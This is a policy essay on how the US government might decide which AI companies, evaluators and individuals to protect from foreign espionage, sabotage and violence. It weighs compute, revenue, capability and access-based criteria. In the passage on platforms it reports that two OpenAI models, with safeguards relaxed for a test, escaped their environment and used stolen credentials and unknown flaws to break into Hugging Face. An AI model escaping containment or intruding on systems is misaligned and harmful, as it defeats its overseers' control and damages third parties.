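The computing power, or compute, used to train a model is a proxy for what a thief would gain by stealing it. Training a large model takes months on scarce chips, but the result is a single file, and whoever steals the file gets the model without needing the chips to train it. This would matter a good deal to China. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that Chinese AI companies regularly name access to advanced chips as one of their greatest constraints. His testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, cites estimates that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year.

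Engineers usually estimate the operations in a model's main training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable weights) the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens it trains on. The six counts the operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. A model that uses 450 billion parameters per token and trains on 27 trillion tokens, or 60 for each of those parameters, would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train, slightly below California's line.

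Some leading models also fall below it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). According to a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The inputs in the example above come from Vladimir Nesov's comment on that post. He lowered his earlier estimates for Anthropic's Opus models because of the disclosure.

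Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the compute threshold is enough and, as Nesov points out, Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the company's strongest models used more. But a company that built only models like Anthropic's others, below the threshold, would not count, even if some were among the best in the world when they came out and a foreign state badly wanted its work.

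A more fundamental problem with using compute to decide whom to protect is that better methods reduce the compute a lab needs for a given model, while also making those methods more useful for a rival short of chips to steal. A lab that found a way to train today's best models with a tenth of the compute would have one of the most valuable secrets in the industry, but would be less likely to pass a compute test because of it. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more of these labs for a while, but it would also cover models that nobody would bother to steal, and further progress in methods would undermine the new threshold too.

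Compute is also hard for outsiders to check. Sacks's argument relied on a figure of about 10²⁷ operations for leading models, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ several orders of magnitude above the training runs of its time. Estimates for individual models can be wrong too. Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly four times his revised estimate, which falls below California's threshold. California anticipated some of these problems. From 2027, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend every year whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

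### Spending on compute

Spending is easier to audit than operations because cloud providers send invoices. But a dollar buys more computation as prices fall. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The Kill Switch bill's $100 million threshold would then pay for 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halved, a developer could train a model with twice as many operations without crossing the threshold. Better methods would also reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. A per-model dollar threshold will therefore miss more and more models that are worth stealing.

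A fixed threshold for a company's yearly spending has the opposite problem, because it covers more companies as budgets grow. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You finds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A threshold of $100 million a year was about a quarter of Anthropic's spending in 2023 and is about one four-hundredth of its current yearly rate. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's total includes the cost of running models for customers, while the May proposal counts only training. Still, if other companies' budgets grow nearly this fast, many firms far behind the leaders will soon exceed the threshold.

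An agency could instead set the threshold at a fraction of what the largest developer spends, such as a fiftieth. The threshold would then rise with the industry and not become outdated, but it would still miss a firm whose secret is a way to spend less.

### AI revenue

In a safety law, revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it has little to do with any of the grounds for protection. A company may earn $500 million a year from a product built on someone else's model and have no weights to steal. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, will fail every revenue test as long as it keeps to its plan to release no product until it has built a superintelligent system, even if it has the most valuable model in the world.

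The definition of revenue also matters. SB 53 counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a small lab owned by an oil company could meet the revenue threshold through its owner's oil sales. The Kill Switch bill counts only revenue from the AI system it covers. Both use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in January 2027 would not qualify until January 2028.

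Brookings estimated that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including Microsoft and Meta. A list that short is convenient for a regulator, but using it to decide who gets protected would mostly help companies that can already hire their own security staff. Revenue would be more useful for deciding who pays than who gets protected. For example, two companies might both qualify for an emergency cyber team, but the government would charge the richer one for the team's time.

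### What the models can do

Capability is the most direct test of public harm, since the danger of a stolen model depends on what the thief can do with it. The Readiness bill has a good definition because it is based on what would happen if a hostile state got the technology. It covers the theft of "core algorithmic insights" as well as models and weights, and it includes theft through public interfaces, which would include distillation. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a Senate version with a similar scope.

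One way to measure capability is to combine many tests into a single score, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. That gives a fair idea of which models are ahead overall, but a model with a middling score could be unusually good at breaking into computers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast while becoming harder to measure. They base this on public models, but the model most worth stealing is often one that the public has not seen.

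Labs do have internal measures, such as pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to help pace AI development. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A spy would care a great deal about those skills, so loss alone would be a poor guide to what needs protecting.

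Comparing models with human experts creates a different problem, because more models will match experts as they improve, including some whose weights anyone can download. An agency that relied only on the Readiness bill's examples would have to protect an ever longer list. It could avoid this by also asking whether stealing a model would give a hostile state something it could not already get. Officials would need to know what that state has, so the answer will depend partly on secret intelligence, as the NSA's classified test for covered models already does.

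### Weights, contracts and known attacks

A simpler test is whether a company has unpublished weights worth stealing. This fits the public-harm argument for protection well, and it would cover even companies that never trained a model. Labs rent computers from cloud providers, so copies of their weights may be stored in buildings they don't own. Feith therefore wants defences to cover data centres, cloud providers and contractors as well as labs. But weights are only one kind of secret, so the test would miss a chip designer, or a start-up with a new training method but no large model.

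Government contracts can serve as a proxy for service to the state. They are easy to verify, and they give officials a reason to deal with a company before anything goes wrong. But they are a poor guide to what a company holds, since even a vendor that sells a chatbot subscription to a government office has a contract. In a submission to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) proposed a better use for contracts, as an incentive to accept protection rather than a test of which companies qualify. The intelligence agencies would offer every frontier lab regular penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in. Labs could refuse, but would then lose access to defence and other sensitive contracts.

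The most direct test of threat is evidence that a company has been targeted, such as a break-in, a suspicious job applicant or a foreign agency's plan that American spies have seen. But almost every company receives fraudulent emails, so officials would have to separate ordinary crime from the work of a capable state. The test also favours companies that are good at noticing attacks. Anthropic has its own counterintelligence staff and will detect approaches that a ten-person firm would miss, so an agency that counted reports might conclude that the small firm was safe. The most serious problem is that officials often get the evidence only after the theft.

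### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

Feith's main concern about start-ups is that officials notice them too late. In his testimony, he describes firms working on quantum computers, fusion or satellites. When a prototype works, the company has something that Chinese intelligence wants and has crossed what he calls a "counterintelligence threshold", though few national-security officials had any reason to know about the company six months earlier.

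The idea improves on the tests in the safety laws because it is based on a thief's incentives. A foreign state has reason to steal a technology when the likely gain is greater than the cost and risk of the operation, and when it can't buy or build the same thing more cheaply. A company may therefore cross the threshold without growing, for instance because a new export ban stops China from buying its product. It can also drop back below the threshold if it publishes its method or a competitor makes that method obsolete. Whether a technology is worth stealing also depends on the country, since a state that already has it may have no use for a stolen copy.

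Feith wants the government to give companies more help as they become more important. As companies with strategically significant technology "cross identifiable thresholds", the government would offer them better threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact and voluntary security assessments. It would also help with cyber defence, insider threats and foreign investors. Stronger obligations would come later, for companies that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. He says the government "should not turn every promising startup into a classified defense contractor".

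It is sensible to give start-ups a first warning before requiring a heavy security regime, because founders might otherwise choose not to call the FBI. Feith treats frontier labs separately. He wants a "compact" in which they meet serious standards while the government supplies intelligence and vetting. His approach would therefore give a lab already known to be important less time before its obligations began.

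The main gap in the proposal is that Feith does not say what the "identifiable thresholds" are. He concedes that Washington has no systematic way to tell when a company crosses one. He says officials often find out because a company wins a defence contract, happens to know the right person in government or suffers an intrusion. He recommends that the intelligence agencies lead a formal effort, with the FBI and several departments, to identify such companies, but he doesn't explain how.

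### Who could notice in time

The company is usually the first to know that its technology works. But it may not know that a foreign state wants the technology, and founders tend to overrate their own inventions. Investors can compare many companies, but they profit if the government certifies one of their holdings as strategically important. Feith also lists investors among the channels through which China looks for technology, so some of the people best placed to spot a promising firm may be working for China.

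Cloud providers could report unusually large training runs. Kaplan's disclosure makes this less reliable than it used to look, since a modest run can now produce a leading model. Evaluators can find out what a model does, but only after a developer shows it to them. Agencies that fund research see promising work early, but only if the inventors apply for grants.

American intelligence agencies have an advantage over all these groups because they can sometimes see what foreign spies are looking for. If a Chinese agency starts collecting the names of people who work on a particular kind of chip, American officials learn something about the technology's value that they couldn't learn from revenue figures. They may learn this before anyone has approached the company. But this works only where American spies have good sources, and a lack of reports doesn't show that a company is safe.

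Any broad search would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 start-ups have something that a foreign state would work hard to steal. A screening method that recognised 90% of those 50, and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others, would pick out 45 of the right companies and nearly 500 of the wrong ones. Only about one flagged company in twelve would deserve the attention. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the companies sought are rare. An agency could reasonably send all 540 or so companies a briefing, but sending them all an emergency cyber team would waste a great deal of money.

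The most practical arrangement would probably let any company ask for a first conversation without having to prove its importance, and let intelligence officials approach companies whose technology has begun to attract foreign interest. Founders can ask only if they know the option exists, so listing a phone number on a government website would not be enough.

### Eight test cases

The table applies the criteria to eight organisations, using thresholds of 10²⁶ operations, $100 million a year spent on compute and $500 million in AI revenue. Several entries are judgements based on incomplete public information, and an agency would need private figures to settle them.

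| Organisation | 10²⁶ operations | $100m on compute | $500m AI revenue | Frontier model | Secrets worth stealing | US government contracts | Known target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably, for its largest models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights and methods | Has had some | Yes, by its own account |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Probably | Yes, mostly from chips | No | Chip designs | Yes | As part of the chip industry |
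| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | Probably | No, if it keeps to its plan | Unknown | Methods, perhaps weights | None known | Not publicly |
| Amazon, as an open-weight developer | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unreleased models, customers' data | Yes | Yes, its data centres |
| Hugging Face | No | Probably not | Probably not | No | Private files and passwords | Unclear | Yes |
| METR | No | No | No | No | Labs' confidential information | None known | Not publicly |
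| A university group | No | No | No | Rarely | Methods before publication | Often research grants | Varies |
| Mistral | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unreleased models and methods | None known | Not publicly |

Anthropic would qualify on almost any reasonable test. The other companies are more useful cases because whether they qualify depends on the criteria.

**Suppliers.** Nvidia designs the chips on which most leading models train. A definition of AI companies that covered only model developers would exclude it, although a thief who could make chips like Nvidia's would have something useful for every future model. Feith names American chip companies as counterintelligence targets, along with TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The case for giving Nvidia intelligence and vetting help is therefore about as strong as it is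 for a frontier lab. The case is weaker further down the supply chain. Attackers might get into a data centre through a company that makes ordinary server racks, but it is enough to warn that company and have the data centre's owner check the racks.

**Open weights.** Amazon and Mistral publish the weights of some of their models. Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, so the main argument for guarding a frontier lab no longer applies to those models once they are released. An open-weight developer can still have a claim to protection, because the weights are secret until the release date, and a thief who got them early could search for weaknesses in products that would soon use the model. The developer may also keep its training methods and data secret after the release.

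For open-weight developers, sabotage is a more serious worry than stolen secrets. Someone who secretly altered an open model before its release could affect every business that installed it, and the developer could not recall the copies. An open-weight developer may therefore need less help keeping secrets and more help checking for tampering. Its staff can receive death threats, as other companies' staff can. Amazon has a further claim to protection, whatever it does with its own models, because it rents computers to other companies and may hold their secrets.

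The laws handle open weights unevenly. The Kill Switch bill applies to a company that offers its system through a hosted service, a programming interface or a "similar mechanism", which may or may not cover a plain download. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security consider how a company releases its weights when revising the definitions. A protection scheme should consider this from the start, and for each model separately, because a company may publish the weights of one model and keep those of another private.

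**Foreign companies.** Mistral is French, so France has the first responsibility for protecting it, and American taxpayers have little reason to guard its Paris offices. But if China stole a dangerous model from Mistral, it could use the model against American hospitals as easily as one stolen in San Francisco, so the United States has good reason to pass on warnings, probably through French intelligence. If Mistral ran a data centre in Texas, American agencies could offer that site the same help as a domestic company's. Sharing secret intelligence directly with a foreign firm is riskier, and the risk depends on who owns and controls the firm. Feith makes a related point about Foxconn, a Taiwanese maker of AI servers with a large presence in China, when he says that a company's nationality does not settle whether its equipment is secure. The same caution applies to an American start-up whose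 largest investor answers to a hostile government.

**Platforms.** In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' usual safeguards for the test. Lieu and his co-sponsor cited the incident in support of the Kill Switch bill, though *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) notes that the draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The bill's thresholds would very likely cover OpenAI but not Hugging Face. That makes sense for a law about shutting down dangerous systems, but the same definition would be a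 bad way to choose which companies to protect. Although Hugging Face trains no frontier model, an intruder who altered popular files there could harm a great many users, which is a good reason to offer it cyber defence.

**Evaluators.** METR fails every numerical test in the table, but it learns things that a rival lab would want to know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that confidential details would not help rival developers move faster. METR's staff had already seen that evidence while assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

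More evaluators will soon be in this position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's June framework would also require evaluators to have security proportionate to the sensitivity of what they can access. If a lab's secrets deserve protection, they should also be protected when the lab shares them with others. Otherwise, spies will target the nonprofit evaluator, which is less well guarded. This argument covers only the people and computers that handle the secrets, so it wouldn't justify protecting an evaluator that tests only public models.

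Early research is hard to judge from public evidence, whether it happens at Safe Superintelligence or in a university group. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Safe Superintelligence has made a breakthrough. An agency could offer the company briefings now and ask for a confidential demonstration before offering scarce resources. A university group normally intends to publish, so its secrets may last only a few months. It could use advice on suspicious visitors and a secure place to keep unpublished results. Permanent security rules would be a mistake because they would slow the open exchange that makes university research productive. The Kill Switch bill exempts systems offered only for academic use, which is reasonable for a regulation, but copying the exemption into a protection scheme would deny help to researchers who had asked for it.

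### A list, a number or tiers

The government could name the companies it will protect. A fixed list is quick to draw up, and the companies on it know they are protected. With only half a dozen frontier labs, officials could get the first version mostly right. But they would tend to choose firms they had already heard of, and being on the list could help a company attract customers and investors. They might include Safe Superintelligence because its founder is famous and miss an unknown firm with a better method. The list would also need constant revision, and publishing it would help spies choose targets.

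A numerical threshold treats companies more equally and makes favouritism harder. A firm can work out in advance whether it qualifies, at least if the agency defines the number clearly. But no single figure in the table separates the organisations that need help from those that don't. A compute threshold would miss efficient labs, and a revenue threshold would miss labs that sell nothing. Combining figures changes whether a rule more often leaves out organisations that need help or includes ones that don't. SB 53 keeps the group small by requiring a large frontier developer to pass both of its tests, while the May proposal lets in more companies by requiring them to pass only one, and neither would cover METR.

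Graded tiers, which are close to what Feith has in mind, would work better because some forms of protection cost much more than others. The lowest tier could be open to any organisation with a plausible account of a secret that a foreign state might want. Members would get briefings and a named contact, and officials would not need to measure anything. For the next tier, an agency would examine an organisation's technology and judge whether its theft or sabotage could seriously harm the public. If so, the organisation could get security assessments and emergency cyber help, and small organisations would pay less or nothing. The highest tier would be for organisations that hold the most dangerous unpublished models or equally valuable secrets, such as advanced chip designs. These organisations could get government help with vetting and site security.

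Under this scheme, Anthropic and Nvidia would belong in the highest tier and Hugging Face in the middle one. METR's secure systems would be in the same tier as the secrets stored on them. A university group would normally start in the lowest tier and could move up while it had a very important unpublished result. A numerical threshold could still save time if it were used as a presumption that evidence can rebut, as in the European Union's AI rules.

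Tiers create several cutoffs to argue over instead of one, and the middle and upper tiers depend on expert judgement, which is slow and can be biased. A company just below the highest tier might complain that its rival gets help with vetting and it doesn't. But a mistake matters less with tiers than with a single list, because a company placed one tier too low still gets that tier's help.

Officials would also have to move companies to lower tiers. A model that leads the world may be worth little to a thief within a year, and its developer may have published the weights by then. Agencies are usually reluctant to tell a company that it has become less important. If a place in the upper tiers expired after a year unless the agency renewed it, officials would at least have to review the case.

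## Which people should count

Even at a company that deserves the highest tier of protection, most employees need no special protection themselves. Recruiters, lawyers and cooks rarely hold secrets that a foreign state wants, and few strangers know their names. Some people with a good claim to protection, such as a retired engineer or a critic who receives death threats, don't work for an AI company. An agency therefore needs criteria for individuals as well as for companies. It could choose people by job title, access to sensitive systems, public visibility or how hard they would be to replace. It could also do a personal threat assessment, which is an official judgement of who might attack someone, how capable the attackers are and how likely an attack is.

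### Job titles, fame and market value

A rule based on job titles, such as one covering the chief executive and chief scientist of every frontier lab, would be easy to apply because officials could often find the names on company websites. But titles are a poor guide to what someone can do. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff", whether they train unreleased models or build features for an app. Companies also choose their own titles, so a lab could give people senior titles just to get them protected.

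Frazier names six experts: Sam Altman; Ilya Sutskever; the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li; Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI; Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer; and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. Frazier identifies Murati and Karpathy partly by jobs they had already left, so a rule based on job titles would need to specify whether former titles count.

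His evidence that such people matter is mostly what others will pay or do to have them. OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him, Meta put $15 billion into an effort that included hiring Wang, and Sutskever raised billions of dollars for a company with little to show beyond a sparse website. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of Meta's money bought a 49% stake in Scale AI. Altman's return shows that his staff wanted him in charge, which matters a great deal to OpenAI's investors but much less to the country. Sutskever's backers are betting on what he may do.

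A list based on fame or market value would include a lab's chief executive but miss the engineer who maintains the servers where the lab keeps its model weights. Her salary may be ordinary for the industry, nobody bids publicly for her, and no journalist has written about her. But if she copied the weights for a foreign state, that state would have what RAND calls the "crown jewels" of the lab's work. A well-run lab would not let its chief executive copy the weights, because he has no need to.

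Fame is still useful evidence that someone is at risk from lone attackers, who usually choose people they have heard of. The document found on the man accused of attacking Altman's home, for example, listed AI executives and investors. Foreign intelligence services, however, can find an obscure engineer through a conference paper or an online CV, and the Russian accused of following Palantir's staff allegedly had files on ordinary employees. A researcher can also become famous overnight if a video of them spreads online. An agency could sensibly treat sudden publicity as a reason to check whether someone is in danger, without promising protection to everyone who receives it.

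### People who are hard to replace

A person is hard to replace if important work would go much more slowly or badly for a long time without them. How hard someone is to replace matters when judging the harm from violence against them, but it hardly matters for theft. For example, a systems administrator whom a lab could replace in weeks could still give away its best model in an afternoon.

Judging who is irreplaceable is difficult even for specialists. *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, listed the top 100 US-based AI researchers by papers published, by citations, and by h-index, which combines the two. The three lists contained 217 different people in total, compared with 100 if they had been identical. The most prolific author averaged 75 papers a year, and CSET notes that some scholars doubt whether anyone can contribute meaningfully to so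 many.

Lists like these are also flawed for this purpose because they reward publication, and so favour people whose best ideas are already public. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired. A young researcher whose employer forbids her to publish might be far harder to replace and appear on none of the lists.

A researcher's colleagues would be better judges of her importance. An agency could ask a lab which projects would stall if one person disappeared, and for how long, though the lab might exaggerate to get free help. If only one researcher understands a training method, the lab can have her teach it to two colleagues, which costs less than bodyguards. This protects the project if she falls ill, resigns or is attacked, but it also gives spies two more people to approach.

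### Access to sensitive systems

Several writers on AI security already sort staff by what they can reach. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that labs match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists.
- Those who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would also undergo a review of their foreign contacts.
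- The few who could move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks modelled on those for government security clearances.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with labs and security specialists to defend AI against the most capable states. The group wants labs to be able to withstand operations with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff and budgets of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, a lab would assign every position one of five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. It would review the levels every year and whenever a job changed.

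Everyone would fill in a disclosure form based on the one for US security clearances, and people at levels 4 and 5 and their referees would also be interviewed. The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian, would have to approve any copying or moving of weights.

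Both schemes classify people by what they could do, so they would include an obscure engineer whom a list of famous names would miss. They also require less guesswork than judging replaceability, because a lab can look up who has permission to open which files. But the records have to be accurate. Someone who changed teams last year may still have their old permissions, and a cleaner or repairman may be able to reach a server without having a password for it. Thiergart and colleagues deal with the second problem by having a level 5 employee escort outside workers at all times.

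### From vetting to protection

These tiers can help in deciding whom the government should protect, although they weren't designed for that. The people who could do the most damage by betraying a lab are also the people a spy would most like to bribe, deceive or threaten. A lab that has worked out who can move its weights has therefore already identified most of the people who need warnings about foreign intelligence services. Using the tiers saves effort and bases the help on potential harm to the public rather than on rank.

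A person's level is a poor guide to their risk of violence. A chief executive with no access to the weights might sit at one of the lower levels even if he receives more death threats than the rest of the company combined. A level 5 custodian who is unknown outside the lab may need warnings and secure devices but no guard.

Computer access also does not fully reflect what a person knows. A researcher without access to the weights may still remember the training method that made the model good. According to a RAND report on protecting such insights, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them much harder to contain than weights. An agency that used access tiers to choose whom to brief would need to add people who know important methods, and their colleagues may be the only ones who can identify them.

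Vetting and protection can also call for opposite responses to the same fact. Suppose a custodian has large gambling debts. A vetting officer might take away his access because the debts give him a motive to sell secrets. An official whose job is to protect him would want to warn him that a friendly lender may be a spy, and perhaps help him find honest advice about his debts. If people always lose their jobs for admitting such a problem, they will hide it, and both officials will learn of it too late. And if the custodian is already working for a foreign state, he could learn from a protective briefing how much the investigators know.

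Good internal controls reduce the need to protect individuals. If two people must approve every transfer of model weights, a kidnapper or blackmailer who controls one of them still can't get the weights. A register of everyone at level 5 would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, so a lab that shares it with the government should send it to as few officials as possible.

### Personal threat assessments

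Of the five criteria, only a threat assessment directly addresses the danger to a particular person. An analyst would ask who might want to harm her and whether they have the means, know where she lives or works, or have taken any steps towards an attack. An angry message from an anonymous account on another continent may only need to be recorded, but the same message needs a police response that day if the sender has bought fuel and booked a flight to her city.

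This approach also lets protection change with the threat. An executive may be in danger for a month after a product launch and then drop out of the news. The government can then reassess the threat and end his protection without having to decide that he is less important. Britain already decides some public figures' protection case by case.

But assessments take skilled people a long time, so no agency could do them for every employee of every lab. They also depend on people reporting threats. A lab with a large security department can send officials an organised file on each threat to its executives, while a freelance researcher may delete the threatening messages and hope they stop. Analysts also have a reason to err towards protection, because an agency gets blamed when it refuses someone who is later attacked, but hardly anyone notices when it guards someone who was safe.

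An agency should therefore assess people individually only when deciding on bodyguards or relocation. Access or secret knowledge should be enough to qualify someone for a briefing. Fame can prompt an assessment, and the agency might use replaceability to choose between two people in equal danger when it doesn't have enough guards for both. Job titles are useful mainly as shorthand, once someone has checked what the people who hold them do.

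### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the kind of help matters. The yearly public benefit of protecting someone is the chance of a successful attack in a year, multiplied by the loss to the public if it happens and by the share of the risk that protection removes. The chances, losses, shares and briefing cost in the table are invented for illustration. The $80,000 is Frazier's figure for witness protection, and the $1.2 million is the average for the biggest corporate spenders on executive security.

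| Person and help | Yearly chance of attack | Public loss | Risk removed | Yearly public benefit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, bodyguards | 1% | $500 million | Half | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Engineer, full protection scheme | 0.05% | $200 million | Half | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Engineer, briefing | 0.05% | $200 million | A tenth | $10,000 | $5,000 |

On these numbers, a full scheme for the engineer would cost more than it is worth to the public. A briefing would remove much less of the risk, but it would be worth twice its cost.

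These results depend heavily on uncertain estimates. The full scheme would pay for itself if the chance of an attack on the engineer were above 0.08% rather than 0.05%. No analyst can reliably tell a risk of one in 2,000 from a risk of one in 1,250. The $500 million loss is probably too high, because other people could take over the chief executive's job. At $100 million, the benefit of guarding him would be $500,000, well below the cost. The engineer's figures may be too low if the model she can copy is very dangerous. They may also overstate the benefit of the full scheme, because guards and a new address do little to stop a bribe.

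The table also assumes that nobody else would pay for guards. When Frazier wrote, OpenAI was already advertising for an "executive protection operator". If a lab would have hired equally good guards for its chief executive anyway, the government's guards don't reduce the risk, and the public benefit falls from $2.5 million to zero. If there were an 80% chance that the lab would have hired them, the expected benefit would be $500,000, which is still less than the cost.

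Secret intelligence is different because the lab can't buy it. By the table's figures, a warning that removed 5% of the chief executive's risk would be worth $250,000 a year, and it might take a government official only a few hours.

The calculation leaves out the harm to the victim, which is a reason for ordinary police help rather than for special treatment.

### Families and former staff

An attacker who comes to an employee's home endangers everyone who lives there. Frazier points out that the US Marshals protect witnesses' dependents as well as the witnesses, and it would make little sense to guard an AI researcher but not her children. A spy who can't frighten an engineer may also get what he wants by threatening her husband. Protection should cover the people an employee lives with, and any other relative who has been threatened or approached because of the employee's work. Covering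 every relative would cost a great deal and help very few people.

Relatives abroad are harder to help. American officials can't guard an engineer's parents in Shanghai, but they can give her a confidential way to report that someone has visited them. Federal security clearance guidelines treat foreign influence as a risk, so her report could count against her in vetting. If she expects to lose her job over it, she has good reason not to report the visit, and her silence would help the people pressuring her parents.

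Former staff may still have valuable knowledge after they lose access. A foreign company may find them easier to approach than current staff, because it can offer them a job openly. The draft SL5 standard would impose restrictions on level 5 staff after they leave. An agency that uses access to decide whom to brief should likewise keep briefing people for perhaps a year after they leave, and longer if their knowledge is still valuable. AI methods go out of date quickly, so few people would need this for long. A threat from someone with a personal grudge may last much longer and doesn't depend on what the former employee remembers, so officials should assess it separately.

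### Whistleblowers and critics

Any protection scheme that employers run will suit whistleblowers badly, because the employer may be the organisation they fear. A lab is unlikely to nominate an engineer for protection when she has just accused it of hiding a safety problem, and its security staff may even see her as a threat. According to official US guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues. An honest employee who keeps raising a problem that her managers want to ignore could easily fit that description.

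Employment laws protect whistleblowers from only some of the dangers they face. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't stop a stranger who has found a whistleblower's address. Whistleblowers should be able to ask the government for protection directly, and the officials who assess the threat to them shouldn't give their names to the lab. If the complaint concerns a lab's work for an intelligence agency, a part of the government outside that agency should handle the request.

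Critics of AI companies, and supporters who don't work for a lab, usually have no access to secrets, so they qualify only if someone threatens them. Officials should then apply the same standard they would use for an executive. A journalist who receives credible death threats for criticising OpenAI needs an assessment as much as Sam Altman does.

For some critics, the greatest danger may come from the state. Frazier tells the story of Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist whose crop research made him valuable to a hungry country. By 1929 his government was keeping a file on him because it suspected him of conspiring with its opponents. Officials seized him in 1940, and he never appeared in public again. The United States is not Stalin's Soviet Union, but a critic may reasonably hesitate to give the FBI her travel plans and a list of her contacts. An agency should be able to warn her about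 a threat without collecting either.

### Outside researchers and start-up staff

Outside safety researchers who see a lab's secrets should get the same warnings as employees with the same access. But the extra security could become an excuse to shut them out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. It also calls for a shared set of access tiers, which would let a lab and an outside evaluator agree in advance on the protection each test requires.

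About 74% of the researchers in CSET's study worked at universities during the period for which CSET counted their papers. Most secrets at universities last only until publication, so a list of the country's most eminent AI researchers would consist largely of people with few lasting secrets. Some academics are exceptions, such as a professor who also works for a lab. An academic who is threatened still deserves help, whatever she publishes.

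Academics and other outsiders may also have a claim to protection if they serve the government. The White House's June 2026 memorandum orders officials to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts to help with national-security problems when needed. The memorandum includes no promise to protect these experts. If a foreign state took an interest in a professor because she had joined the reserve, the government would owe her at least a warning, since her work for it would have drawn that interest.

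At a small start-up, one person may design the method, run the servers and hold all the passwords. Sorting staff into access tiers is of little use when everyone belongs in the top tier. The founder may be very hard to replace, and an attacker needs to deceive only her. Frazier notes that less famous experts and people at poorly funded start-ups may have no private protection. Public money spent on them is therefore much less likely to pay for guards an employer would have bought anyway.

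### Foreign nationals and the Commerce letter

American AI depends heavily on people from other countries. Of the 217 leading researchers CSET looked at, 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and China was the most common place of origin, with 50. Four of the six people on Frazier's list were born abroad. IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) reports that 25 of the 42 US companies on Forbes's list of top AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence lab were all immigrants, and seven were born in China.

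These figures give an idea of how much the country could lose by driving such researchers away, but they don't show how many people a rule about foreign nationals would affect. CSET made no claims about immigration status, and many of the researchers it counted may be US citizens by now. Its data also end in 2022 and come mostly from universities, and labs publish no comparable figures about their staff.

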